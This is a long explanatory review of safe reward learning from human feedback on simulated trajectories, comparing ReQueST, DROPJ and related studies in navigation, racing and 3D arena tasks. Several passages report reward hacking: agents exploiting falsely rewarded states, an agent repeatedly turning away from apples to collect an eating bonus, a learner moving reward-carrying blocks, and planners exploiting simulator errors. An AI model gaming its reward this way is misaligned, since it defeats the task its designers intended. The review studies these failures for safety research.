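An answer about passing through walls isn't much use to a robot that can't do it. But log p only measures how unlikely something is. If the floor were dry and the robot slipped once in a million attempts, the slip would lose as many points as the trip through the wall. A large λ therefore discourages questions about rare accidents as well as impossible events, even though rare accidents are much of what the agent needs to ask the expert about.

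When Reddy and colleagues tuned the method for information instead of realism in the racing game, most of the questions showed similar behaviour in a more extreme and less realistic form. The exception was the novelty question, in which the car headed for the boundary of the map, where the picture is just white, instead of staying still. Nobody had labelled this white area before, but the label is of little use to a driver who stays near the road.

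Leike and Reddy report that the best value of λ varied from task to task. Reddy and colleagues set it to zero in the navigation task. This seems reasonable because the agent could be at any pair of coordinates in the square, and a question about any of them has a clear answer. With images, a search that ignored realism could produce pictures that a person cannot interpret.

### A square with a trap

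In the navigation task, the goal is towards the lower left of the square and the trap towards the upper right. The agent starts at (0, 0) in training and at (1, 1) in the test.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods adapted from earlier work, in which the expert labels trajectories that the agent has carried out in the training environment. Some of these trajectories were random and others maximised the predicted reward. The agent stays near the goal in training, so the expert never labels the trap.

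The comparison methods missed the trap and also learned that it was good to keep going up and to the right, past the goal. For example, suppose the agent has a neutral label at (0.1, 0.1) and a good label at (0.3, 0.3). A rule that classifies a point as good whenever its coordinates add up to more than 0.5 fits both labels, but it also classifies (0.8, 0.8) as good, where there may be a trap. The data doesn't show where the goal region ends, because the agent always approached it from the same side.

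ReQueST's reward model made the same mistake at first. It predicted the most reward past the goal, towards the upper right, so its early high-reward questions showed the agent going there. The simulated user labelled those transitions as neutral or unsafe, which corrected the extrapolation in the next reward model. In the example above, a single neutral label at (0.6, 0.6) would be enough to eliminate the faulty rule.

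After enough questions, the reward model detected all the unsafe states and the agent never crashed, while the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as the number of questions grew, while the comparison methods' crash rate stayed between about 70% and 90%. ReQueST reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of the tests, and the comparison methods almost never did.

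If ReQueST succeeded in 60% to 80% of tests and crashed in almost none, then in most of the remaining tests it must have neither crashed nor completed the task. Those failures are better than crashes, but they are still failures. Asking about imagined states also produces a safe agent only if the expert answers enough questions. The crash rate started at 90%, so an expert who stopped after the first few questions would have deployed an agent about as dangerous as the alternatives.

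A two-dimensional square is easy to search. If a trap covered 5% of it, 60 random points would have a 95% chance of hitting the trap at least once. The sides of a square trap that size are about 22% as long as the sides of the whole square. In ten dimensions, a trap with the same proportions would fill about one part in three million of the space, and it would take nearly 10 million random points to have the same chance of hitting it. ReQueST uses a better search method than random sampling, but its success in the square is weak evidence of how well its novelty questions would find a small danger in a complicated world.

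### Testing for false goals

Reddy and colleagues also directly tested whether the method corrects reward hacking before deployment. They measured the reward model's false positive rate, the share of neutral and unsafe states that it classifies as good. A planner can exploit these misclassified states by collecting predicted reward there without doing the task.

With ReQueST, the reward model came to mistake neutral or unsafe states for the goal only rarely. The comparison methods continued to extrapolate incorrectly beyond the goal.

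An agent with a low misclassification rate could still hack its reward, because a planner searches for high reward instead of visiting states at random. If the square had 10,000 cells and the model misclassified 1% of them as goals, the planner would need only one of those 100 false goals to be easier to reach than the real one. The success rate is better evidence because it measures what happened after the planner searched for high reward. ReQueST did well on both measures, which suggests that its questions removed most of the errors the planner would otherwise have used.

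The test covers one kind of reward hacking, in which the reward model gives a high score to behaviour that the user would immediately call neutral or unsafe. If the user also considered the behaviour good, asking the user about high-reward behaviour would only confirm the error.

### Car Racing

Reddy and colleagues used the racing game to test whether the method works with images. In this game, unlike in the square, the agent needs a learned simulator to predict the effects of its steering.

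In Leike and Reddy's published chart, ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Kazantzidis and colleagues later trained an agent with the true reward, and it reached about 2,800 in their version of the game, so ReQueST probably had a good deal of room for improvement.

Leike and Reddy say that the agent was significantly better than the others at driving to new patches and avoiding the grass. Both claims can't be confirmed from the total reward alone. With +10 for a new patch and −1 for a step on the grass, a score of 1,700 could come from 170 patches and no grass, or from 190 patches and 200 steps on the grass. These rewards also make the agent tolerate a high risk of leaving the road, so the racing result is mainly evidence of good driving, and the evidence on safety comes from the experiment in the square.

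There was a third task, classifying images of handwritten digits, but it has no ditch or cliff and so says little about unsafe states.

### Which questions helped?

Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiments with different subsets of the four kinds of question. The usefulness of each kind depended on the task and on how much data the reward model already had, and no kind was best throughout.

This makes sense because disagreement between networks is informative only after they have learned something. High-reward questions are most valuable when the model is wrong about the goal, as it was early on in the square, and become repetitive once the agent drives well. A designer who doesn't know the task in advance should probably keep all four kinds, even though some of the expert's time will go to questions that turn out not to matter.

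Computing the questions also takes time. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the racing game, their computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise one 50-step trajectory. The version that spent the least time on the grass used 75 trajectories, so the person would have had to wait about four hours. They found it quicker to let the person drive around in the simulator.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection: ReQueST needs a label for every state in a trajectory, while a comparison needs only one answer for two whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues also draw their questions from the planner's search. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this several times. Early sequences are varied and often poor, while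 late ones are close to those the current reward model scores highest. They save some sequences from every round and ask about the pairs whose answers should be most informative.

The late attempts serve the same purpose as ReQueST's high-reward questions, because a person who sees them can correct the reward model if it gives high reward to something undesirable. The early attempts add variety without extra work. But Liu and colleagues' agent acts in the real environment while it is still learning the reward. This is a serious drawback when some states are unsafe, and ReQueST avoids it.

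### How much was unknown?

Reddy and colleagues describe a setting with "unknown dynamics, an unknown reward function, and unknown unsafe states", but their experiments made each of these unknowns easier to deal with than it sounds.

In the navigation task, the starting state and the dynamics were both supplied by hand. Each question was a single transition, and λ was set to zero. This removed log p, the only term in the objective that ties a question to the dynamics. The program could therefore ask the expert about the trap without working out how an agent might get there. The dynamics mattered only when the planner chose its actions.

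The navigation result is therefore good evidence that labels on simulated states can train a reward model to recognize a trap the agent has never visited, but it isn't good evidence that an agent can learn a simulator accurate enough to simulate the trap.

The racing game is a better test of this, because the simulator came from recordings and the final score came from the real game. An agent whose simulator badly misrepresented the steering would be very unlikely to score 1,700. But the dynamics stayed the same between training and use, and Leike and Reddy acknowledge that they tested only simulated domains with relatively simple dynamics, and that a good simulator can be hard to obtain when the images and dynamics are complex.

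The expert labels visible transitions, so the labels remain valid even if the simulator gets the probabilities of those transitions wrong. The designers can later improve the simulator and keep the labels, as long as the pictures the expert labelled resemble what really happens.

The reward function was also only partly unknown, because the designers chose the value of each label and the reward model could learn from labelled demonstrations before the program made its first query.

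In *ReQueST* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a program answered all the questions in place of a real person. According to a remark in the accompanying code, all labels came from "a synthetic oracle". In the square, such a program can check whether a point lies in the goal or the trap, without the errors or fatigue that could affect a person's answers.

Labelling imagined states was harder in the racing game, because its reward function depends on the true positions of the car and the road patches, which an imagined picture doesn't provide. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore argue that the true reward function cannot label imagined states. They say the simulated user in the earlier work was itself a reward model, trained on many expert and random demonstrations.

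If so, the experiment needed a large labelled dataset just to create its simulated user, and an agent that didn't know the reward would have no such dataset. This doesn't invalidate the result, because the researchers measured the final score in the real game, and errors in the simulated user's labels would probably have lowered it. But a network's labels are likely to be easier for another network to learn than a person's, because a network always labels the same picture the same way. The later experiments by Rahtz and colleagues and by Kazantzidis and colleagues both used real people.

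### When the test resembles the training

ReQueST's advantage depended on distribution shift. When the agent started in the same kinds of places in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse.

An agent that always starts next to the goal doesn't need to know about a trap on the other side of the square, and labeling the trap leaves the expert with fewer labels for the part the agent will use. ReQueST uses some of the expert's time to prepare the agent for unfamiliar situations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to meet them and how much harm it could do there. Ordinary methods may be the better choice for a game that always starts in the same place, but probably not for a robot that people will put down wherever they like.

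The large difference in the navigation test also has two possible sources. ReQueST searched for informative queries, and it could use any point in the square, while the comparison methods could use only places that the agent had reached from (0, 0). A method that queried random points from the whole square would have had only the second advantage, but it might have learned about the trap almost as quickly because such a small space is easy to cover. The main comparison therefore shows the value of imagined states more clearly than the value of searching for informative ones.

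### The danger in the recordings

Asking about imagined states makes reward learning safe, but training the simulator still requires recordings from the environment. Reddy and colleagues collected them through random exploration, which Rahtz and colleagues point out is potentially unsafe. A car that steers at random soon ends up on the grass, and a real one might end up in a ditch. The agent would then have entered unsafe states while making the recordings, before reward learning began.

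One reply from Reddy and colleagues is that the designers can reuse the simulator. The dynamics don't depend on what anyone wants, so a single set of recordings can serve many tasks. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for robots with many users, who could each have their own reward function but share one simulator.

Reusing the same recordings for several tasks reduces the number of errors needed to collect data for each one. If the recordings include 20 slips into a shallow ditch and the designers use them for ten tasks, that is 2 slips per task, far fewer than an ordinary learner would need. Reuse helps less when an error is irreversible. If the first slip destroys the robot, there may be no second task in which to use the recordings.

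The other reply is that the designers can train the simulator on recordings of safe demonstrations by people who already know how to avoid the dangers, instead of recordings of random exploration. This avoids entering unsafe states to collect data, but the simulator then has to predict accidents without any examples of them. The navigation task doesn't show how well this works, since the simulator there was exact everywhere.

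As a compromise, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that designers record controlled failures, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For a danger such as a cliff, designers can treat the area close to the edge as the unsafe state, so that a careful person can record it and the expert can label it without anyone going over.

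Rahtz and colleagues tested the stricter version in their 3D world. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new feedback. The new agent was about as safe as the one whose simulator was trained on all the recordings.

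## What happened when real people gave the feedback?

In the original ReQueST experiments, a program answered every question. Rahtz and colleagues had paid contractors answer the questions and make the recordings. They also moved the task to a three-dimensional arena, which the agent sees in first person as a small colour image.

### Apples beside a cliff

The arena holds three apples. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds. The cliff version has no walls, so the agent can fall off. It comes in three sizes, and the smallest is the hardest because the edge is closest to the apples.

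Twenty contractors explored this world for eight hours each, 160 hours in total, and produced 15,000 recordings to show the agent how the world works. To show it what to do there, a contractor spent eight hours drawing score curves for 500 clips of random behaviour. The program then used the first reward model to synthesise 200 more clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low, and drawing curves for these took another two hours. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, which is less than four hours' work at the average pace. The exploration therefore took at least 16 times as much human time as the feedback.

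Rahtz and colleagues left out ReQueST's questions about disagreement and novelty. These were probably unnecessary in this world, because an agent that moved at random fell off the edge in about half of its episodes, so random clips were likely to show the danger. Random clips would be much less likely to show a rare danger.

The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the random agent ate one. The ordinary learner, which trained on the true rewards, ate all three, but only after the 900 or more falls described earlier. Rahtz and colleagues report that ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes that contractors made while recording.

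A twentieth of 900 is still 45 falls. The researchers say they did not try very hard to prevent them, and expect rewarding contractors for being careful would bring the number close to zero. That seems plausible, since a fall in a video game has no consequences for the player. But a person operating a real machine near an edge may also explore less of the area beside it, which would leave less data for training the simulator.

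The agent was also slow. Even with 50 machines, it needed about 15 minutes of computing for a 15-second episode, because each time it planned, it simulated 128 action sequences of 100 steps. A robot could not plan this way without much faster hardware or a simulator that needs less computing.

### Why labels failed here

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the three labels from the original method, with "good" for eating an apple. The resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. The first round contained only about ten examples of eating, so the first reward model was poor. The program then used this model to choose the clips for the second round, so it had little chance of finding better examples.

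Rahtz and colleagues suspect that labels also make the search itself harder. Suppose the agent in a simulated clip stands a few metres from an apple. If it turns slightly towards the apple and takes a step, a drawn curve rises a little, so the program can detect the improvement. With labels, both versions of the clip are neutral, and the program gets no signal until the agent eats the apple. They could not test this explanation because their label-based reward models were too poor.

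Labels had worked in the racing game, where a car that rolls forward keeps reaching new road and earning "good". The failure with apples is therefore weak evidence against labels in general, but it suggests that labels need either frequent successes or another way of finding examples, such as asking a person to act out a success in the simulator.

### Blocks that carry the reward

In the second version of the arena, the danger is the pair of red blocks that carry the ordinary learner's reward. The environment sends a reward of r by moving one block r metres further from the other. If the agent pushes the other block, the distance and every reward the agent receives are wrong for the rest of the episode.

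The ordinary learner pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. Its reward then stayed high whatever it did, so the reward no longer indicated when it had eaten an apple, and it barely learned the task. ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task, although that agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were harder to avoid.

However, the two learners had different information. The ReQueST agent learned from the contractors' curves and did not use the signal from the blocks, so moving the blocks could not corrupt its training. The contractors also had instructions to give the lowest score whenever the agent came close to a block, while the ordinary learner received no penalty for touching one. The experiment therefore does not compare two ways of learning the same rule. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that feedback is safer when it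 reaches the agent through a channel the agent cannot alter.

### The hand-written bonus

The researchers wrote the bonus for eating by hand because their reward model processed one image at a time and so could not detect that an apple had just disappeared. They added the bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which they took to mean that the agent had eaten an apple.

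The agent found another way to earn reward. It walked up to an apple, then repeatedly turned sharply away until the apple was out of view and turned back. This was possible because the contractors had to draw 0 whenever no apple was visible. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would have predicted a sudden drop when the agent turned away. Each rule was reasonable, but together they rewarded the agent for looking at an apple and then looking away.

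ReQueST's high-reward questions are meant to expose this kind of behaviour before deployment. Here, ReQueST searched for clips that scored well on the reward model alone, without the bonus, so the questions did not test the part of the objective that the agent exploited. A designer who adds a rule to a learned reward should also include that rule when choosing the questions.

The researchers also helped in less visible ways. They trained a small model on the curves, looked at the ones it fitted worst, corrected any errors, and repeated this until they found no more. They made sure that about 30% of each training batch showed the agent close to a danger. They also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agents performed in the "real" arena, which Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge nobody could do in a real application. Their count of unsafe events in training includes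 only the contractors' mistakes, not any falls during these trials.

### Driving inside the simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues kept the learned simulator but changed how people use it. Their method, DROPJ ("Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications"), addresses the same three unknowns as ReQueST. It assumes that the designers have recordings without rewards, and a user who understands the environment reasonably well and can answer questions about simulated clips.

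The method has four steps.

1. The designers train a simulator on the recordings. For the ordinary racing game this took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.
2. A person drives inside the simulator with the arrow keys. They play ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, and deliberately visit unsafe states as well as safe ones.
3. The program picks pairs of 20-step clips at random from this driving. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answers train the reward model.
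4. The planner simulates 15 action sequences, starts the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again after four steps.

The second step replaces ReQueST's slow search for informative trajectories, because a person who knows what grass looks like can steer onto it at once. All 500 comparisons therefore came from about five minutes of driving, or 10,000 steps. Each comparison used two 20-step clips, for a total of 20,000 steps, so each step of driving appeared about twice on average.

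The researchers also tested intermediate versions to find out which change mattered. DROS uses ReQueST's labels on clips from a human driver. DROP replaces the labels with comparisons, DROPe adds the option of a tie, and DROPJ adds the questions about safety.

| Method | Source of the clips | Feedback | Answers for the best model | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Program | Labels | 3,675 | 102 minutes |
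| DROS | Human driver | Labels | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| DROP | Human driver | Comparisons | 500 | 59 minutes |
| DROPe | Human driver | Comparisons with ties | 500 | 62 minutes |
| DROPJ | Human driver | Comparisons with reasons | 500 | 66 minutes |

ReQueST's user also had to wait about 242 minutes for the computer. Waiting and answering together took 5 hours and 44 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 11 minutes for driving and answering in DROPJ.

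Most of this difference is computer time, which a faster machine would reduce. The difference also depends on the choice of ReQueST model. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the model with the highest return needed only 2,205 labels and 145 minutes of waiting. Its user would have spent about as long answering questions as DROPJ's. The time saved is still useful, because few people want to spend two and a half hours at a computer waiting between questions, but little of it is time spent making judgements.

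### Did the driver ask better questions?

The driver's clips were more varied than ReQueST's. They averaged 25.64 on a measure of how much the states within a clip differ from each other, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. When the researchers plotted the states on a map, the driver's clips also covered most of it more evenly.

A few regions of the map appeared only in ReQueST's clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise. This is reasonable for a racing game but doubtful for safety, because an overlooked danger is likely to be rare, and a person can steer only towards the dangers they think of. The researchers suggest a sensible compromise of starting with human driving, then running one or two rounds of ReQueST's search to look for gaps.

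DROS earned a higher return than ReQueST at every number of labels, but the evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. The July paper reports p = 0.0605 from a one-sided test and finds no difference in time on the grass. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the earlier conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, had described the gain in return over ReQueST as significant for all the other methods. It is safer to say that human driving clearly saved time and may also have produced a better agent.

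Comparisons made a larger difference. After 20 minutes of feedback, every method that used them had a considerably higher return than DROS. One reason may be that the patches of road were hardly visible in the simulated pictures. To compare two clips, the person only had to see which car got further, but to label a step "good", they had to guess that the car had reached a new patch from clues such as the accelerator being on and a bend getting closer.

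### What the significance tests show

The tests also found less driving on grass with reasons than without them.

| Comparison | p-value for return | p-value for time on grass |
|---|---|---|
| DROS and DROPJ | 0.0002 | 0.0149 |
| DROP and DROPJ | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| DROPe and DROPJ | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

These numbers come from ten drives by one trained model for each method, and the researchers had picked the best model of each method by its results. The tests therefore show only that these two models drive differently on new tracks. Retraining both methods with new driving and new answers could produce a larger or smaller difference, and ten more drives by the same models would not help predict the new difference.

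A second annotator independently answered the same DROPJ questions, and a reward model trained on those answers led to a return of 2,086 with no contact with the grass. This is very close to the first result, which makes it less likely that the first annotator was unusually good or lucky. However, both annotators watched clips of the same driving in the same simulator, so the comparison checks only their answers.

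*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026), from another group, also offers some support. It reports that using people's stated reasons improved on the accuracy of other reward models by up to 1.5 times under distribution shift. Those reasons help the model identify what a preference is about, while in DROPJ a reason only changes how strongly a comparison counts. The two results therefore support using reasons in general more than they support DROPJ's particular formula.

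### The price of staying on the road

In the conference paper, putting extra weight on safety lowered the agent's average return from 2,423 to 2,097 and the share of its steps spent off the road from 6.3% to 0.0%.

An episode has 1,000 steps, so the faster car spent about 63 of them on the grass. The game gives 10 points for each new patch and deducts 1 for each step off the road, so the faster car must have covered about 249 patches and the careful one about 210. The careful car avoided those 63 steps on the grass but covered 39 fewer patches, worth 390 points, which is a loss of about 6 points for each step avoided. It therefore does worse under the game's scoring. Someone who thinks a step on the grass is worse than losing about 0.6 of a patch should still prefer it.

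Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the careful car slowed down before bends, while the others often kept going and slid briefly onto the grass. They recommend the faster versions for a race and DROPJ for a city centre.

The conference paper also tried other labels for the two kinds of preference.

| Label for ordinary preferences | Label for safety preferences | Average return | Steps off the road |
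|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1,014 | 19.2% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −689 | 78.8% |

The first three rows support the researchers' claim that reasons make the agent safer, but the fourth fits it less well. Safety still has the higher label there, which is all that their theorem requires, but the car spent almost twice as long on the grass as it did when the program ignored the reasons. In this game, safety apparently needed a label of 1, the only value that requires an unlimited gap in reward, and not just a higher label than other preferences. Each row describes a single trained model, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but the difference in time on the grass is large.

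### When one accident leads to another

The harder racing game, which has potholes that slow the car down and other cars that drive slowly along the track, took much more work. For the version with both obstacles, the person drove for about 30 minutes inside the simulator. The reward model needed 1,500 comparisons, which took nearly four hours to answer at about 9 seconds each. Training the simulator took 42 hours.

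With potholes alone, the agent that gave safety preferences more weight avoided more grass and more potholes. It also earned a higher return, because the less careful agent kept getting stuck. Whether safety and progress conflict depends on the environment, and an agent that does not know the dynamics cannot tell in advance.

Once other cars were on the road, the researchers started with a label of 1 for every kind of preference and then lowered one or two of the labels slightly. The table shows how the car's behaviour changed.

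| Label lowered to 0.98 | Grass | Potholes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes and cars | Almost none | More | More |
| Grass | More | Very few | None |
| Cars | Less | Slightly more | More |
| Potholes | Slightly less | More | Slightly more |

A change of 0.02 was enough to alter which dangers the car accepted. This is probably again because the reward gap jumps from limited to unlimited, so a designer has no fine control near the top of the scale, where all the safety labels are.

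In the third row, lowering the importance of collisions also led the car into more potholes, although the weight on potholes had not changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues watched the drives and found that other cars were knocking the agent's car into them. In the fourth row, potholes led to collisions, because a car that had slowed down in a pothole was easier to hit. When the researchers lowered the label for cars to 0.75, collisions often pushed the agent's car off its route altogether.

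An expert can rank dangers by how bad they are, but the dynamics determine which accidents cause which. If the expert cares only about potholes, the agent still needs to avoid the cars that would push it into one. A planner with an accurate simulator and a long enough horizon should avoid those cars without a higher weight on collisions. The planner used here looked 15 steps ahead and compared 15 sequences, so it could easily miss a collision followed by a pothole. The designers would then have to raise the weight by hand, and they would know to do so only if they understood the dynamics better than the agent does.

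Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights, which operators could adjust for a particular environment. They also mention the possibility of learning the weights by optimisation. In the experiments, they found good weights by letting each agent drive in the actual game and counting the accidents.

### What "zero unsafe states" leaves out

Kazantzidis and colleagues say that all their methods except the ordinary learner visited no unsafe states during training. This is true of reward learning, which took place entirely inside the simulator, but the claim leaves out the recordings used to train the simulator, which included deliberate driving on the grass.

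The 600 recordings for the ordinary game contain about 600,000 steps. If only 1% of these were on the grass, that would be 6,000 unsafe steps, far fewer than the ordinary learner's 50,000 but still well above zero. The true share may be higher or lower. Readers can check it in the original recordings, which are linked from the project's code repository, *DROPJ* by ilkaza.

One defence of DROPJ's count of zero unsafe events in training is that the method assumes the recordings already exist. A company with years of driving data, including some accidents, would cause no further harm by training a simulator on it. Rahtz and colleagues make the same argument about watching people do tasks they would be doing anyway. But they also counted their contractors' mistakes as unsafe events in training, so their count is not comparable with DROPJ's zero.

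The zero also leaves out unsafe steps taken during the search for good weights. The agent in the last row of the table of labels spent 78.8% of its steps off the road. Over ten drives of 1,000 steps, that is nearly 8,000 unsafe steps from testing one bad setting. This does not matter in a game, but with a real car, the designers would have to choose the weights in the simulator, and the results would depend on whether it reproduced the accidents correctly.

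It is hard to say how far the results extend beyond these games. Grass, potholes and the edge of a platform are easy for anyone to recognise, and two people are too few to show how experts would disagree about a less obvious danger. The studies do show that ordinary people can judge imperfect simulated pictures well enough to train a competent agent, which the original ReQueST experiments had not settled.

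### Simulated answers and a small robot

Liu and colleagues' method, MoP-RL, also combines comparisons with a learned simulator, but a program gave all the feedback in their experiments, so the results add no evidence about people. The program never made mistakes, and it skipped pairs that were nearly equal. The simulated tasks were two versions of a maze, a robot arm that scratches an itch and a one-legged robot that does a backflip. They left tests with users and safety-critical tasks to future work.

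Their results are more useful for estimating how much experience a simulator needs. In the simpler maze, with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 practice runs. PEBBLE, a method without a learned simulator, needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its simulator, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. For a single user, MoP-RL therefore needed 1,030 runs in total and PEBBLE needed 350. If both methods could reuse their early exploration for new users, their totals would be equal at five users, with 1,150 runs each. In the harder maze, where the agent saw only pictures, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of its tests and PEBBLE in none, even with more runs.

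Liu and colleagues also generated comparisons without asking anyone. Their program trains an imitator on a few demonstrations, runs it in the simulator with some of its actions replaced by random ones, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. With ten demonstrations, this raised the success rate in the harder maze from 25% to 69%. The assumption seems sensible near a ditch, where an imitator of a careful driver would fall in more often as more of its actions became random, if the simulator can model the fall.

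An earlier experiment by some of the DROPJ researchers used a physical robot. In *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), eight people trained a small wheeled robot to cross a grid without entering the cells that stood for water. In an unfamiliar cell, the robot usually proposed two moves before acting. The person said which they preferred and whether either would end in the water. After a warning, the robot asked about other moves.

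Training took about five minutes on average. In 1,000 simulated repetitions of a similar procedure, the agent entered the water about 20 times in total, while an ordinary learner did so at least 20 times in a single training run. This method needs no recordings or simulator, and it learns which moves to make without learning a reward function. But the person has to stay with the robot and predict the result of every move. That is easy on a small grid but much harder for a car approaching a bend, where the person may not know whether it will slide. DROPJ lets the person see a simulated result first. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest testing it next on a laboratory robot.

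## What goes wrong when the learned simulator is wrong?

Even if an expert comments carefully on every simulated clip, the agent can still reach an unsafe state, because the expert judges only what the simulator shows. The planner uses the same simulator to choose actions, so one error can distort both the learned reward and the plan. The simulator can omit a real danger, show an event that could never happen, or contain small errors that lead the planner to choose actions that score well only in simulation.

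### A danger that never appears

Suppose the designers record people steering the robot through the corridor on dry days, when it never slips. In the resulting simulator, the robot always gets across, and the expert correctly labels every crossing good. On a wet day, the real robot slips one time in five. More comments would not help, because none of the clips the expert sees shows the robot slipping.

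The agent also needs to know how likely a fall is, not just how bad it is. If a fall has a reward of −100 and ends the episode, the corridor is worth 0.8 · 10 − 2 − 0.2 · 100 = −14. But a planner that predicts no slips values it at 8 and chooses it over the detour, which is worth 5. The simulator therefore has to show the expert what a fall looks like and predict how often the robot will fall.

Recordings can miss a rare danger even when people visit the place where it occurs. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one slip, people would have to cross the corridor 14 times if the robot slips once in five attempts, and about 3,000 times if it slips once in a thousand.

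Rahtz and colleagues looked for gaps in their simulator by steering through it with a keyboard and trying things that the recordings might not cover, such as walking off the edge backwards. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it only covers dangers that somebody thinks of.

### A danger that isn't there

Suppose the simulator is right about the corridor but falsely shows the floor of the detour giving way one time in ten. With a penalty of 10 for a fall, the corridor is worth 4 and the detour 5. The false falls lower the detour's predicted value to 0.9 · 10 − 5 − 0.1 · 10 = 3, so the planner sends the robot into the corridor. The expert labelled the false falls unsafe, which was correct for the pictures shown.

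The simulator also put the red blocks in arbitrary places when the agent's first view did not include them. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by always starting the agent where the blocks were likely to be in view. A robot deployed in a building may start where it can't see the objects that matter.

A false event can also damage the reward model, depending on what the model takes as input. Rahtz and colleagues used a model that scores one picture at a time, so a false ditch mainly lowers the score of pictures that contain a ditch, as it should. Kazantzidis and colleagues used a model that scores a state together with an action and learns from comparisons of whole clips. If a clip shows safe floor giving way, training can lower the reward for driving on that floor, and this error remains after the designers repair the simulator.

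Their annotators could skip a comparison when artefacts made a clip unclear. In the ordinary racing game, at least one of the two annotators skipped 210 of the 600 comparisons (35%), and both skipped 172. Not all of these skips were due to artefacts, because the annotators also skipped ambiguous cases and the clips of cars returning from the grass. In the version with obstacles, the simulator produced more artefacts and the annotators had to skip more comparisons.

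If the expert skips pictures that the simulator draws badly, this prevents false comments, but the reward model isn't trained on those pictures. The planner uses the same simulator, so the reward model still has to score such pictures during planning, and its scores for them are guesses.

Some of the blur probably comes from the training method. Rahtz and colleagues trained their simulator to minimise the squared difference between predicted and real pixels, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If the robot slips one time in five and nothing indicates when, the prediction with the lowest average error shows a faint ditch over a mostly dry floor, and no label fits that image. The simulator in the racing game instead learns several possible outcomes and picks one at random, so it can show either a slip or a crossing.

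### A planner that finds the errors

A simulator can be right about nearly all action sequences and still mislead a planner, because the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot will glide over the ditch if it reaches the edge at one particular angle. A robot moving at random would seldom reach the edge at that angle, but a planner that tries many angles will choose it once it tries it, because no accurate prediction looks as good.

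Comparing more sequences makes this more likely. If sequences are independent and 1% of them have such a falsely attractive prediction, a planner that compares 15 (the number in the racing experiment) finds at least one of them 14% of the time, and a planner that compares 128 (the number in the apple experiment) finds at least one 72% of the time. The racing planner also chose from simple manoeuvres that its designers considered sensible, which limited its ability to exploit errors but also to find good plans.

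The contractors' instructions in the apple experiment could also let the agent benefit from the simulator's errors. Contractors had to draw a reward of 0 whenever a video became too blurred to follow, and −10 when the agent was too close to the edge. A plan whose simulated video turns into a jumble of colours can therefore score better than one whose video clearly shows the agent too close to the edge. Rahtz and colleagues saw long simulations lose coherence in this way, but they do not report that their agent exploited it.

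Apples also appeared and disappeared in the simulation, and the predicted rewards fluctuated with them. An apple that vanished when the simulated agent was close to it could trigger the hand-written bonus for eating in the plan, even though the agent would have eaten nothing in reality.

Frequent replanning limits the effect of the simulator's errors, because each new plan starts from a real image of the environment, but it can't prevent a fall that happens before the next plan. The racing agent replanned every 4 steps and the apple agent every 50. Kazantzidis and colleagues also found that clearing the simulator's memory every 50 steps helped slightly, possibly because it stopped errors from building up.

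Designers could in principle test the finished agent in the simulator before using it, but Rahtz and colleagues write that their simulators did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough for this. Even a better simulator would be a poor test of plans that exploit its errors, because it would make the same false predictions again. A second simulator, trained separately on other recordings, would be a more independent check.

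### Does the simulator need to have seen a fall?

The two human studies seem to conflict on whether the simulator needs recordings of unsafe states. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, the new agents were not significantly less safe in either the cliff or the blocks environment. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise designers to include past failures or controlled unsafe recordings so that the simulator covers enough states and actions.

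The first result is narrower than it sounds. The contractors had made few mistakes, so the experiment compared a simulator trained on few falls with one trained on none. More importantly, the filter kept all the recordings of agents that went near the edge without falling. The contractors had instructions to visit the edges and to look at things from many angles and distances, so the simulator could still learn what the edge looks like from close up.

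That was enough because the contractors gave the lowest score for coming too close to the edge or a block, as well as for falling or touching a block. The reward model learned to penalise the last strip of safe floor, so an agent that stays off this strip can avoid falling without having learned what a fall looks like.

In the racing game, the unsafe state begins where the road ends, and the annotators did not have to mark a strip of road beside the grass as unsafe. They judged clips of cars on the grass, so the simulator had to generate such clips. It also had to predict how a car moves on grass, since a car that has left the road must steer back. A fall from the platform, by contrast, ends the episode, so there is no recovery to predict.

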